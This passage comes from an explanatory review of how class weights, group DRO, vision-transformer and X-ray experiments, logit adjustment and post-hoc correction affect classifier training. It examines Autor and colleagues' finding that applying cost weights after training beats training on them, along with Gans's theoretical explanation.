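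*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, the small 2025 project mentioned earlier, supports the main finding. Weights had an effect early in training that later faded, and L2 regularisation restored some of it while dropout did not. But L2 regularisation helped only when the training classes were balanced. If that holds more widely, it won't help when engineers most often use class weights, which is when the classes are unbalanced.

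### Accuracy on the worst-served group

A preference can also concern groups within a class. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a network can do well on average by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinarily trained network classified 97.3 percent of test images correctly, but only 60.0 percent in the group where it did worst.

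Sagawa and colleagues tried to fix this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). The method increases a group's weight during training whenever its loss is high, rather than setting the weights in advance. The aim is to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst.

With standard settings, group DRO did little or nothing on two of the three datasets tested. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. Accuracy in the worst group was 41.1 percent with or without group DRO. The network already classified all the training groups almost perfectly, so hardly any training loss remained for the weights to multiply. It did poorly on the rare group because it failed to generalise from the few training examples. Waterbirds was a partial exception, since group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0 to 76.9 percent.

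They then increased the L2 penalty by a factor of 10,000 on Waterbirds and 1,000 on CelebA, so the networks could no longer fit all the training data. Group DRO now reached 84.6 and 86.7 percent accuracy in the worst group. Ordinary training with the same penalties did worse than before, at 21.3 and 37.8 percent, because a network that must make some errors will make them where they add least to the average loss. Group DRO's preference for the rare group therefore needed regularisation to have much effect.

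Fixed weights also worked on the two image datasets when Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and the stopping time. Here "upweighting" means drawing every group equally often. The figures are test accuracy in the worst group, in percent, and MultiNLI is a task about whether one sentence follows from another:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
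| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On Waterbirds, upweighting raised worst-group accuracy by 24 points and lowered average accuracy by 2 points, which many designers would accept. On MultiNLI, it lowered both. Sagawa and colleagues think it overemphasised the rare group there at the expense of the others. Weights based on group size don't reflect how hard each group is to learn, whereas group DRO adjusts to this during training.

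Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that making a network larger can increase its errors on minority groups even as its average accuracy improves. They attribute this to training favouring solutions that memorise fewer examples. If 95 percent of waterbirds appear over water, a network can rely on the background and memorise the other 5 percent. Upweighting those exceptions failed in very large models. Deleting majority examples until the groups were more equal worked, because relying on the background then leaves a larger share of examples to memorise, but this discards most of the data.

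### Losses that preserve a preference

The fading result depends on the tail of log loss, which falls exponentially as an example's $m$ grows. With this tail, weighting an example amounts to subtracting a constant from its $m$, and that constant matters less as $m$ grows. Wang and colleagues replaced the tail with one that falls as a power of $m$, such as $1/m$. A weight $w$ then gives a loss of $w/m$, which is the same as dividing $m$ by $w$, so the weight still matters when $m$ is large.

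In the two-patient example with a 99:1 weight, the sick patient's $m$ now settles at the cube root of 99, or about 4.63, times the healthy patient's. The boundary stays at $-0.64$ however long training continues. The cube root also appears in Wang and colleagues' theorem about a linear classifier and two clusters of data in very many dimensions. If one class is $\tau$ times as common as the other and the test set is balanced, the rare class needs a weight of about $\tau^3$, not $\tau$, to get a low error. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least one in eight when the imbalance is severe.

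To test this on networks, they trained on ten times as many cat images as dog images, and separately on a small part of CelebA. They used no regularisation and kept training after the networks reached 100 percent training accuracy. Test accuracy was as much as 9 percentage points higher with the weighted power-law loss than with weighted log loss. Raising the weights to a higher power further improved accuracy with the power-law loss but made little difference with log loss. Early stopping improved accuracy with both losses, and the power-law loss kept a significant lead on cats and dogs.

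With this loss, the weights affect the trained network again, but the best ratio between them no longer matches how many times worse one error is than the other. In the network experiments, Wang and colleagues used the largest exponent that still allowed stable training. For cats and dogs, that exponent turned a weight of 10 into about 32. An engineer using this loss for a medical preference would have to find the right ratio by testing.

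Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, kept log loss and changed the log odds inside it. For an example of class $y$, their loss is

$$\omega_y\log\left(1+e^{\iota_y}e^{-\Delta_y m}\right).$$

Here $\omega_y$ is an ordinary class weight, $\iota_y$ is a shift added to the log odds, and $\Delta_y$ is a factor that multiplies them. When $m$ is large, the loss is close to $\omega_ye^{\iota_y}e^{-\Delta_ym}$, so the shift acts like a weight and its effect fades in the same way, while the factor's effect lasts. With $\Delta=\tfrac13$ for the sick patient and 1 for the healthy one, the sick patient needs an $m$ three times as large to reach the same loss, and the boundary settles at $-0.5$. Kini and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers on any separable dataset, only the ratio of the factors determines the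 final boundary.

The factor also multiplies the slope of the loss, so at the start of training a factor of $\tfrac13$ reduces the influence of the rare class, the reverse of what the designer wants. A shift in the rare class's favour can compensate during this phase, so the vector-scaling loss combines the factor and the shift.

They compared the methods on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes, with 100 times as many images in the commonest classes as in the rarest. In the "long-tailed" versions the class sizes fall gradually, and in the "step" versions half of the classes are equally rare. These are accuracies in percent on balanced test images:

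| Training method | CIFAR-10, long-tailed | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-100, long-tailed | CIFAR-100, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 71.9 | 62.7 | 38.8 | 39.5 |
| Resampling | 71.2 | 65.0 | 34.7 | 38.4 |
| Class weights | 72.6 | 67.3 | 40.5 | 40.1 |
| Shift only | 80.8 | 78.2 | 42.9 | 45.7 |
| Factor only | 79.6 | 73.3 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| Shift and factor | 80.8 | 79.1 | 43.5 | 46.5 |

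The shift alone did better than the factor alone on all four datasets, although the theory predicts that the shift eventually stops working. These networks presumably had not trained long enough for that to happen. The advantage of combining the two is less certain than it looks, because Kini and colleagues tuned the settings on the same images they used for the final scores. The combination includes the shift alone and the factor alone as special cases, so a thorough search should find settings for it that score at least as well as either on those images.

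The results were closer to the theory on Waterbirds, where they trained for 300 epochs and didn't tune the strength of the adjustments. Worst-group accuracy was 68.1 percent with ordinary log loss, 70.1 with the shift, 75.4 with the factor and 76.7 with both. The factor combined with group DRO reached 79.9.

### The features and the final layer

The last layer of a classification network is a linear classifier. The layers before it turn an image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer combines these into a score for each class. Training the whole network with a reweighted loss can therefore change the features, the way the last layer combines them, or both.

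The resampling results suggest that heavy reweighting can damage the features. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, drawing every class equally often lowered accuracy on balanced test images from 38.8 to 34.7 percent. Balancing the last layer should help on a balanced test, so the drop in accuracy probably had another cause. The rarest classes have only about five images each, and the network trained on them repeatedly. This evidence is indirect because Kini and colleagues did not measure feature quality separately.

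Kang and colleagues designed a method in 2020 that trains the network on the unbalanced data, then keeps the features fixed and rebalances only the final layer. The features can then benefit from all the images, and the engineer can change the balance without retraining the whole network. This method is halfway between preference-weighted training and post-hoc adjustment. In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson similarly retrained only the last layer of networks that rely on misleading cues such as the background.

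Weights can also lose their effect when only the last layer is retrained. With fixed features, the theorem on linear classifiers applies to this layer whenever the features separate the retraining data. If the layer is retrained to a perfect fit with class weights, it will again approach the maximum-margin boundary. Using a balanced subset of the data or a strong L2 penalty avoids this, and both take less compute to try on one layer than on a whole network.

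The rebalanced layer may also leave some bias towards common classes. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) further corrects the outputs of finished networks by comparing each class's target share with the average probability the network gives that class, rather than with the class's share of the training images. For networks trained by Kang and colleagues' method, this raised accuracy from 49.6 to 50.1 percent on ImageNet-LT, an unbalanced collection of everyday images, and from 71.2 to 72.6 percent on iNaturalist18, a collection of species photographs. It improved all twelve combinations of method and dataset tested, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The gains are small, but these methods were already meant to correct for the imbalance during training.

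### The same shift inside the loss or after training

The shift that did well in Kini and colleagues' experiments is called logit adjustment, because "logit" is another name for a raw class score. Menon and colleagues described two forms of it in 2021, one for during training and one for afterwards. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) gives both formulas for a dataset in which the most common species has 6,472 photographs and the rarest has five.

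Let $f_y(x)$ be the network's score for class $y$ and $\pi_y$ the share of that class in the training data. The post-hoc form trains with ordinary log loss and then chooses the class with the highest value of

$$f_y(x)-\tau\log\pi_y.$$

At $\tau=1$, this raises the rarest snake's score by 7.2 relative to the most common one's. It extends the earlier base-rate correction to many classes, and *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives it from Bayes' rule in the same way. The training form adds $\tau\log\pi_y$ to every score inside the loss and omits it at prediction time. To reach the same training loss, the network must then produce a higher raw score for a rare snake than for a common one. An ideal learner makes the same predictions with either form.

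In a network that fits its training data perfectly, the effect of the shift inside the loss fades just as that of class weights does. Wang and colleagues point out that the shift therefore needs early stopping or regularisation. The post-hoc form is applied after training, so training can't make it fade, but overconfidence weakens it. In the two-patient example without weights, lowering the threshold to 0.01 puts the boundary at $-1.51$ when $t=10$, at $-0.60$ when $t=1{,}000$ and at $-0.32$ when $t=1{,}000{,}000$. The lower threshold always shifts the log odds by 4.6, which has less effect as the log odds grow.

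The boundary still moves more than twice as far as with 99:1 weights after the same training time. More importantly, the engineer can correct the problem without retraining, by testing several values of $\tau$ on held-out patients. The patients must be held out because a perfectly fitted network's outputs on its training data show almost nothing about how often it will be wrong on new patients.

The shift inside the loss can still beat resampling in practice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compares them on long-tailed CIFAR-100, with the same image augmentation throughout. Balanced resampling gave 45.8 percent accuracy overall and 18.2 percent on the rarest classes, while the shift gave 47.2 percent overall and 26.1 percent on the rarest. Using both corrects twice for the same imbalance, as in the earlier case of applying a cost ratio twice. It gave 31.4 percent on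 the rarest classes but only 45.0 percent overall, because accuracy on the most common classes fell from 62.4 percent with the shift alone to 48.7 percent.

Neither form can supply information that the training images lack. Both assume, as the base-rate correction does, that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this assumption often fails for rare classes, because a few examples cannot represent all the variety within them. Five photographs of a snake species may all show adults in daylight. Raising that species' score by 7.2 will make the network predict it more often, but won't teach the network to recognise a juvenile at night.

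## Does training on the user's own objective give worse results on that objective?

Engineers who put cost weights into training usually expect the model to do better on the weighted objective than one trained without weights. Autor and colleagues call this expectation the aligned learning premise. The reasoning is that weighted training can focus on the image features that help avoid costly errors. They tested the premise on chest X-rays and everyday photographs. In every setting, networks trained without weights had a lower average weighted loss than those trained with weights, once the researchers applied the weights to the unweighted networks' outputs.

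If the effect of the weights only fades, as it did in Byrd and Lipton's networks, an engineer who uses them wastes some effort. In these experiments, the weights seem to worsen results on the measure they define.

### X-rays, cats and maple trees

The X-rays came from the same public collection as those in the calibration study described earlier. Autor and colleagues kept the 91,324 images with a single label, either one of fourteen diseases or "no finding", and trained a network to choose among these classes. The network, DenseNet-121, had already learned general visual features from a large collection of photographs. They used 70 percent of the X-rays for training, 20 percent for testing and 10 percent for deciding when to reduce the size of the training steps (validation).

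Four settings each weighted one disease 99 times as heavily as any other class. The diseases were pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and infiltration (a dense patch in the lung). A fifth setting weighted every class by the inverse of its frequency.

For the photographs, they used a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, a network that cuts an image into small squares and learns how the squares relate to each other. It had also been trained on other photographs first. They trained it further on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, again with a 99:1 weight on one class. They chose the hardest class in each, cats and maple trees, because the network was already nearly perfect on the rest.

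They trained five networks in each setting with weighted log loss and five with plain log loss. They then adjusted the outputs of the second group with the formula for the ideal learner, extended to many classes:

$$p_y=\frac{w_yq_y}{\sum_k w_kq_k}.$$

Suppose a network gives an X-ray a probability of 0.02 for pneumonia, 0.18 for infiltration and 0.80 for no finding. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia and 1 on the others, the weighted values are 1.98, 0.18 and 0.80. Dividing 1.98 by their sum gives an adjusted output of 0.67 for pneumonia.

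Autor and colleagues scored both groups on the test images by weighted log loss and by what they call classification utility. To compute classification utility, they assigned each image to the class with the highest output, then averaged the weights over all images, counting misclassified images as zero.

Changing the weights also changes the size of the loss, and so the size of the training steps. To limit this, the weights were rescaled so that a network that always predicts the base rates has the same loss with and without weighting. On CIFAR-10, this gives each cat image a weight of about 9.2 and every other image about 0.093.

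### What they found

These are averages over five runs, and the last two columns compare applying the weights afterwards with training on them:

| Class with extra weight | Share of images | Loss, weighted training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.3% | 0.805 | 0.749 | 6.96% | 5.82% |
| Cardiomegaly | 1.2% | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.49% | 0.00% |
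| Pneumothorax | 2.4% | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.22% | 2.25% |
| Infiltration | 10.5% | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.40% | 0.00% |
| All, by inverse frequency | n/a | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.73% | 4.00% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.10% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 1% | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.94% |

In every setting except infiltration, the worst of the five runs without weights had a lower weighted loss than the best run with weights. For pneumonia, the runs without weights also had a lower weighted loss after each of the 40 epochs.

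The utility results are weaker. For pneumonia, average utility was 0.292 with weights and 0.309 without them, and the worst run without weights tied with the best run with them. For cardiomegaly and infiltration, two of the four single-disease settings, the averages were equal to three decimal places, so a hospital that acts only on the decision would have gained nothing. We should expect smaller differences in utility than in loss, because moving a probability from 0.7 to 0.8 changes the loss but usually not the decision.

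The large percentages for the photographs also come from very small differences. The standard CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so classifying one more cat correctly raises utility by about 0.0009. The entire gain for cats was 0.001, or about one cat image. The CIFAR-100 test set has only 100 maple trees, so classifying one more correctly raises utility by 0.005, and the gain of 0.009 corresponds to about two tree images.

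### The third arm

For pneumonia, Autor and colleagues also scored the networks trained without weights, without adjusting their outputs. These networks did significantly worse than the ones trained with weights, on both weighted loss and utility. Applying the weights after training therefore worked best, followed by using them in training, and then by not using them.

This is evidence against the idea that the weights' effect had faded. If it had faded completely, the weighted networks would have scored about the same as the raw unweighted ones. Fading also takes a long time, and the gap was there from the first epoch. The best results came within ten epochs, when a network is less likely to have fitted its training data perfectly.

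But Autor and colleagues report the third arm only for pneumonia. The vision transformer was almost perfect on most CIFAR classes, and we would expect weights to fade in that case. Fading would also produce the pattern in the table, because a shift applied after training moves the boundary further than a faded weight does. Fading therefore remains a possible explanation for the results on cats and maple trees.

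Autor and colleagues use the third arm to argue against a second explanation, which is based on statistical efficiency. According to the Gauss-Markov theorem, equal weights give the most precise linear unbiased estimates when the errors in a linear regression have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Autor and colleagues point out that if this explanation were right, unweighted training would have done better without any correction, but it did not.

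The objection is valid against the plain form of the theorem, which compares two ways of estimating the same quantity. Class weights change the quantity being estimated, so raw probabilities will score badly on the weighted loss however precise they are. For a correctly specified logistic regression, as we saw earlier, the most precise method is to train without weights and then shift the constant by $\log 99$. Under this version of the efficiency argument, the corrected outputs should do best and, if the cost ratio is large enough, the raw ones should do worst. The pneumonia runs came out in that order.

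So we can't tell from the third arm whether weighted networks did worse because the loss rewarded learning less, as Autor and colleagues argue, or because a few heavily weighted images made their estimates noisier.

### Did the weighted networks learn less?

A network can score badly on the weighted loss even if it has learned a lot, because its outputs may be miscalibrated for that loss. Let $p$ be the network's output for some group of images and $q$ the true class frequencies in the group. Write $p^w(q)$ for the ideal output under the weights. The average weighted loss is then

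$$\bar\ell^w(p,q)=\bar\ell^w\big(p^w(q),q\big)+\Big(\sum_k w_kq_k\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^w(q)\,\|\,p\big).$$

The first term depends only on how well the outputs separate the classes. The second comes from miscalibration, which an engineer can reduce after training by fitting a correction on held-out images.

Autor and colleagues draw this distinction in their theory, where they define what a network has learned by the true frequencies behind its outputs. But in their experiments they scored the weighted networks' outputs without adjusting them, so the gap of 0.056 for pneumonia could come from lost information, worse calibration or both.

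The inverse formula for class weights would turn the weighted outputs into ordinary probabilities, but scoring those on the weighted loss means applying the weights again, which brings back the original outputs. The formula therefore can't be used to settle this question. The correction has to be learned from data, for example by fitting a single number that scales all the log odds, plus a shift for the weighted class.

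The networks may have been miscalibrated. Autor and colleagues scored single networks, which may be overconfident without the averaging that Caplin and colleagues relied on in 2022. The unweighted networks may have been overconfident too, so the question is whether weighting made the overconfidence worse.

The paper reports losses and utilities but no ROC curves, which would help explain the gap in loss because they depend only on how a network ranks the patients. If the weighted and unweighted networks had the same curve, the gap would mostly come from miscalibration. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) describe the paper as claiming that weights push a network towards the right point on its ROC curve but distort what it learns about the curve.

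### A few images with most of the influence

The test set has about 18,265 X-rays, and 0.3 percent of them, roughly 55, are from patients with pneumonia. With 99:1 weights, these patients make up 23 percent of the total weight, and the effective sample size of the test set is about 1,000. A single patient with pneumonia can add noticeably to the loss if a network gives that patient a very low probability of having it.

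The maple trees are an even clearer example. If the network gives one of the 100 trees an adjusted probability of 0.003, the weighted loss rises by 0.029, which is as large as the difference between the two methods. Repeating the training five times doesn't help much, because the test images stay the same. All five CIFAR-10 runs used the same 1,000 cats, so they measure how much the results vary with the random start and the order of the training images, but not how much they would vary with other test images.

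Pneumonia cases are scarce partly because Autor and colleagues used only X-rays with a single label. Most patients with pneumonia had another finding too, so they were left out. About 1,400 of the 112,120 X-rays in the full collection have a pneumonia label, but only around 270 of the 91,324 with a single label do. The labels are also synthetic. If one wrongly marks a healthy patient as having pneumonia, weighted training gives that mistake a weight of 99.

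Another weakness is that the paper reports the best test-set result each network reached at any point in training. An engineer would have to use validation images to choose when to stop. Taking the best of 40 test scores overstates the performance of both methods and favours the one whose scores fluctuate more. This can't explain the pneumonia result, since weighted training was behind at every epoch, but it could affect the utility comparison, where the differences are small. The best epoch for loss was not always the best for utility, so a network stopped at a single epoch might not reach both reported figures.

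### Noisy steps and borrowed settings

Putting large weights on a few examples also makes training noisier. The X-ray networks trained on batches of 16 images. At a rate of 0.3 percent, only about one batch in 21 contains a patient with pneumonia, but that patient usually has 87 percent of the batch's weight. The network therefore takes many steps on batches without pneumonia, then one that depends mostly on a single X-ray. Training without weights avoids this because every X-ray in a batch counts equally.

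The results for the four diseases partly support this explanation. The task was the same in all four settings, but the loss fell by 6.96 percent for pneumonia, the rarest disease, and by only 1.40 percent for infiltration, the most common. The pattern isn't exact, because the loss fell more for pneumothorax than for cardiomegaly, even though pneumothorax is twice as common.

Noisy batches explain the CIFAR-10 result less well. The photographs came in batches of 512, so a typical batch has about 51 cats and no single image dominates it. Weighted training was still worse, so noisy batches can't be the only cause unless something else, such as fading, explains the cat result. Weighting also causes a problem on CIFAR-10 that larger batches don't fix. The cats get 92 percent of the total weight, which leaves 8 percent for the other nine classes, although the network has to learn what dogs and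 deer look like to recognise a cat.

Autor and colleagues kept the standard training settings for both methods. Other researchers had developed these settings for networks with different losses, and for the photographs the original loss was unweighted. The usual step size may be a poor choice for a loss weighted 99 to 1. Autor and colleagues rescaled the weights, but this only makes the two losses equal when the network predicts the base rates. On CIFAR-10, both losses start at 2.30. A weighted network can then reduce its loss to 0.47 by giving every image the same output, 92 percent cat, while no constant output improves on 2.30 under plain log loss. That leaves the weighted network with much less loss to remove by distinguishing between images, but it trains with the same step size.

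This matters more for the photographs than for the X-rays. The X-ray networks trained with Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the slopes and so largely cancels any change in the scale of the loss. The vision transformer used ordinary gradient descent with momentum, which doesn't cancel such changes.

Autor and colleagues also tried only two kinds of weighting, inverse frequency and a fixed ratio of 99 to 1. Many engineers use much milder weights, and we can't tell from these experiments whether a ratio of 3 or 10 does any harm.

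### Smaller effects with two classes

Three of the four researchers had already studied a simpler version of the X-ray task in *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025), where the networks only had to predict whether a patient had pneumonia. The researchers used the whole collection, in which 1.27 percent of the images have a pneumonia label, and trained 400 networks at each of three weightings. This took about 1,800 hours of computing. For each image, they averaged the outputs of the networks that had not trained on it.

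They then asked whether networks trained on one weighting would have done better with the outputs of networks trained on another. To compare them fairly, they converted all outputs to the weighting that was used for scoring. The table gives the average loss, multiplied by 100:

| Share of weight on pneumonia in scoring | Trained at 70% | Trained at 90% | Trained at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
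| 90% | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 99% | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

In every row, the networks trained with the least weight on pneumonia did best. Even on the 99 percent objective, a hospital would do better to train at 70 percent and convert the outputs. The pattern is statistically significant ($p=0.001$ after correcting for multiple comparisons). It contradicts the simple picture in which training finds the best solution for its loss from a fixed set, because the solution found at 70 percent was evidently in that set and would have given a lower loss at 99 percent.

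Caplin and colleagues could not reject a looser model in which the network behaves as if some solutions carried an extra penalty. But the evidence for this model is weak, because when they repeatedly redrew the data at random, the estimates satisfied its conditions in only 53 percent of the samples.

The effect is also tiny. On the 99 percent objective, training at 70 percent reduces the loss by about 0.4 percent, compared with the 6.96 percent that Autor and colleagues found for pneumonia. The table has no results for equal weights, so the full effect of weighting could be somewhat larger, but probably not by much, since going from 90 to 70 percent made so little difference.

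*Modeling Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the article, concluded from the same losses that weights closer to equal are better for almost any reasonable objective, because the network learns more. Three weightings on one task can't support such a general claim, and the journal version makes a much weaker one.

Autor and colleagues suggest that the effect grew because choosing among many classes is more complex than answering yes or no. That may be right, but other differences between the two studies could explain the growth equally well. Pneumonia was about four times as common in the binary data, and the binary study used mildly weighted networks for its comparison. Most importantly, averaging dozens of networks removes much of the noise and overconfidence of any single one. If weighting mainly makes individual networks noisier, averaging should shrink the gap a great deal.

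Autor and colleagues also cite a 2022 comparison of cost-sensitive methods by Vanderschueren and colleagues, which they say concluded that including the costs somewhere in the decision process matters more than whether they enter during training or classification. This agrees with Elkan's view that weights in training make little difference, and with the third arm for pneumonia, which left the costs out altogether and gave the worst results. Autor and colleagues say their own findings for two classes are broadly consistent with this work, so the claim that weights in training do substantial harm rests mainly on their experiments with many classes.

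### Runs that would separate the explanations

The paper is still at an early stage. Autor and colleagues published it through the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates working papers without peer review. In August 2026, their institute's website still listed the November 2025 version. The 2026 lecture slides repeat the pneumonia result and add no new experiments.

The easiest check needs no new training. Someone with the saved outputs could fit the same recalibration to both groups on the validation images and compare the losses again. The recalibration would have to be very simple, because the validation set has fewer than 30 pneumonia cases. Resampling the test patients would show how much the gap depends on a few of them, and scoring the raw outputs on CIFAR would show whether the weights' effect had faded there.

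If a gap remained, the next step would be to find where in the network it arises. An engineer could freeze each network's features and train a new last layer on them, using the same images for every network and no weighting. If the weighted networks still did worse, that would mean their features contained less information about the diseases. Equal results would mean that weighted training had affected only how the last layer used the features.

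To separate noise from incentives, one could give a weight of 99 to a random 0.3 percent of the training images. These weights would make the steps about as uneven as the pneumonia weights do. But because they don't depend on the diagnosis, the average objective would still be plain log loss, up to a constant factor, and the reward for learning about each disease would not change. If networks trained this way lost as much as the ones with pneumonia weights after the usual correction, noise would be enough to explain the result. If they lost much less, the cause would have to be how the pneumonia weights change the objective.

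Training at several ratios, with the step size and batch size tuned separately for each, would then show how much the harm depends on the training settings. The number of pneumonia images should also vary, because any harm caused by having too few should shrink as more are added.

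## Why might the right objective weaken the incentive to learn?

Autor and colleagues explain their results as an incentive problem. A classifier has to learn which patients are more likely to have pneumonia and choose which number to output for each of them, and one loss function guides both tasks. In their account, class weights correctly guide the choice of output but weaken the incentive to learn, meaning that the loss falls less when the network gets better at telling patients apart.

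Gans developed this account into a theorem that training without preferences is at least as good for every user as training with them. The proof is sound, but it depends on two strong assumptions. One of them holds when an engineer writes 99:1 class weights as 0.99 and 0.01, but fails when the engineer writes them as 99 and 1.

### Learning and choosing

Let $P$ be the output that a network gives a patient, and let $Q$ be the true frequency of pneumonia among all patients who get that output. Suppose a weighted network outputs $P = 0.84$ for a group of patients of whom 5 percent have pneumonia, so $Q = 0.05$. An unweighted network that outputs 0.05 for the same group has learned just as much about it. $Q$ therefore describes what a network has learned even when its outputs are not calibrated.

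The learning identity of Autor and colleagues connects $Q$ to the loss:

$$\mathbb E[\ell(P,Y)]=\mathbb E[\bar\ell(P,Q)].$$

Here $Y$ is the diagnosis, and $\bar\ell(p,q)$ is the average loss from giving the output $p$ to a group in which a fraction $q$ is sick. The identity holds because we can average the loss within each group first and then average across groups. It lets us treat training as if it had two steps, in which the network first sorts patients into groups with different frequencies of pneumonia and then picks an output for each group.

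We already know the best output for each group. Under class weights it is $p^w(q)$, the formula for the ideal learner. If we put this output back into the weighted loss, we get the lowest average loss attainable for a group with frequency $q$, which is called the Bayes risk:

$$H_w(q)=-w_1q\log p^w(q)-w_0(1-q)\log\big(1-p^w(q)\big).$$

The Bayes risk is zero for a group in which everyone is sick or everyone is healthy, since the network can then predict every case correctly. It is highest for some mixture of the two. A network lowers its average Bayes risk by splitting mixed groups into groups whose rates of sickness are further apart.

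### How weights change the value of learning

Take weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which have a ratio of 99 to 1 and average 1, like equal weights. Autor and colleagues show that as the probability of class $y$ rises, the Bayes risk changes at the rate

$$-w_y\log p^w_y(q).$$

A larger weight raises this expression directly, but it also pushes the output for that class towards 1, which shrinks the logarithm. For example, in a group where half the patients have pneumonia, weighting raises the output from 0.5 to 0.99. The weight on pneumonia roughly doubles, but $-\log p$ falls from 0.693 to 0.010, so their product falls from 0.693 to 0.020. The product for the healthy class also falls, to 0.092, because its weight is only 0.02, even though its logarithm grows.

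In the limiting case, where all the weight is on pneumonia, a network that outputs 1 for every patient has a loss of zero. Using the X-rays couldn't lower the loss further, so there is no incentive to learn from them.

With two classes, we can subtract one rate from the other to get the slope of the Bayes risk in $q$. At $q=0.5$, this slope is about $-0.07$ with the weights and exactly 0 without them. Plain log loss still gives an incentive to learn about these patients despite the zero slope. A network can only split groups, and the average frequency of pneumonia across patients must equal the base rate. The gain from a split therefore depends on the Bayes risk's curvature, or how sharply it bends. As Gans points out, adding any straight line to the Bayes risk leaves the learning problem unchanged.

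Suppose the network learns a feature that splits the half-sick group into two equal groups, with sickness frequencies of 0.4 and 0.6. Plain log loss falls by 0.0201 per patient in the group, while weighted log loss falls by 0.0008, which is 4 percent as much. If the feature is hard to learn, a network trained on the weighted loss might well fail to learn it.

But a doctor who treats everyone above 0.01 would treat all these patients anyway. Autor and colleagues note that weighting raises the marginal value of learning at extreme probabilities, and that weighted training could conceivably give the best incentives where the initial learning is very easy. At 99:1, the doctor's threshold is one of these extreme probabilities, so the exception could matter a great deal.

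### Training as a purchase of information

Gans assumes that training ends with whichever $Q$ minimises

$$\mathbb E[H(Q)]+C(Q).$$

The first term is the average Bayes risk under the training loss. The second is a learning penalty, which represents anything that makes patients hard to separate, such as limited data, a small model, a short training run or regularisation. Without this penalty, learning every diagnosis would be optimal under either loss, and the two methods would perform equally well. With it, the network stops short of learning every diagnosis, at a point that depends on the curvature of $H$.

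The theorem also needs a definition of "more informative". Suppose one network sorts patients into two equal groups, with pneumonia frequencies of 0.002 and 0.014. Another puts all the patients in one group, with a frequency of 0.008. The second network's $Q$ has the same average as the first's but less spread, and economists call it a mean-preserving contraction of the first network's $Q$. In general, $Q_0$ is at least as informative as $Q_1$ if $\mathbb E[\varphi(Q_0)]\ge\mathbb E[\varphi(Q_1)]$ for every convex function $\varphi$ (one whose graph never bends downward).

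The diminishing-value condition requires $H_1-H_0$ to be strictly convex, where $H_0$ is the Bayes risk for training without preferences and $H_1$ is the Bayes risk for training with them. This means the preferences must make the Bayes risk bend less at every probability, so that each split of a group lowers the loss by less than it would without preferences.

The comparability condition requires one of the two trained networks to be at least as informative as the other. This excludes cases where one network is better at separating low-risk patients and the other is better at separating high-risk ones. Gans thinks the condition is natural when a single setting, such as training time or model size, determines how much a network learns.

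The contraction theorem follows in a few lines. Let $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ be what the two networks learn. Each is the best choice for its own loss, so

$$\mathbb E[H_1(Q_1)]+C(Q_1)\le\mathbb E[H_1(Q_0)]+C(Q_0),$$

$$\mathbb E[H_0(Q_0)]+C(Q_0)\le\mathbb E[H_0(Q_1)]+C(Q_1).$$

If we add these inequalities, the costs cancel and leave

$$\mathbb E[(H_1-H_0)(Q_1)]\le\mathbb E[(H_1-H_0)(Q_0)].$$

If $Q_1$ were more informative than $Q_0$, the strict convexity of $H_1-H_0$ would make the left side larger than the right, which is a contradiction. Since $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ are comparable, $Q_0$ must be at least as informative as $Q_1$. The proof doesn't need to assume that more informative networks cost more.

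The separation theorem also covers the user's choice of action. Plotted against the probability of pneumonia, each action's expected payoff is a straight line. A user who always takes the best action gets the highest of these lines, which is a convex function. By the definition above, a more informative network therefore gives every such user at least as high an expected payoff, whatever their preferences. So the hospital does best to train the network without preferences and apply them to the outputs, even if it knows its preferences in advance.

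This claim is very broad, but it covers only users who can work out the best action from a probability. The next section discusses users who find that hard, which can reverse the conclusion. The claim also assumes that the network's output is the user's only information. Gans notes that if the doctor also examines the patient, the theorem generally requires the unweighted network to be more informative within each group of patients with the same examination findings, not just overall.

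### What lost information would cost

Gans illustrates the theorem with a network that sorts patients into two equal groups on either side of the decision threshold. Suppose 8 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and a miss still counts as 99 and a false alarm as 1. In the unweighted network's groups, 0.2 percent and 1.4 percent of patients have pneumonia. The weighted network has learned less, so the rates in its groups are 0.7 and 0.9 percent.

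| Network | Patients treated | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 500 | 1 | 493 | 592 |
| Weighted | 0 | 8 | 0 | 792 |

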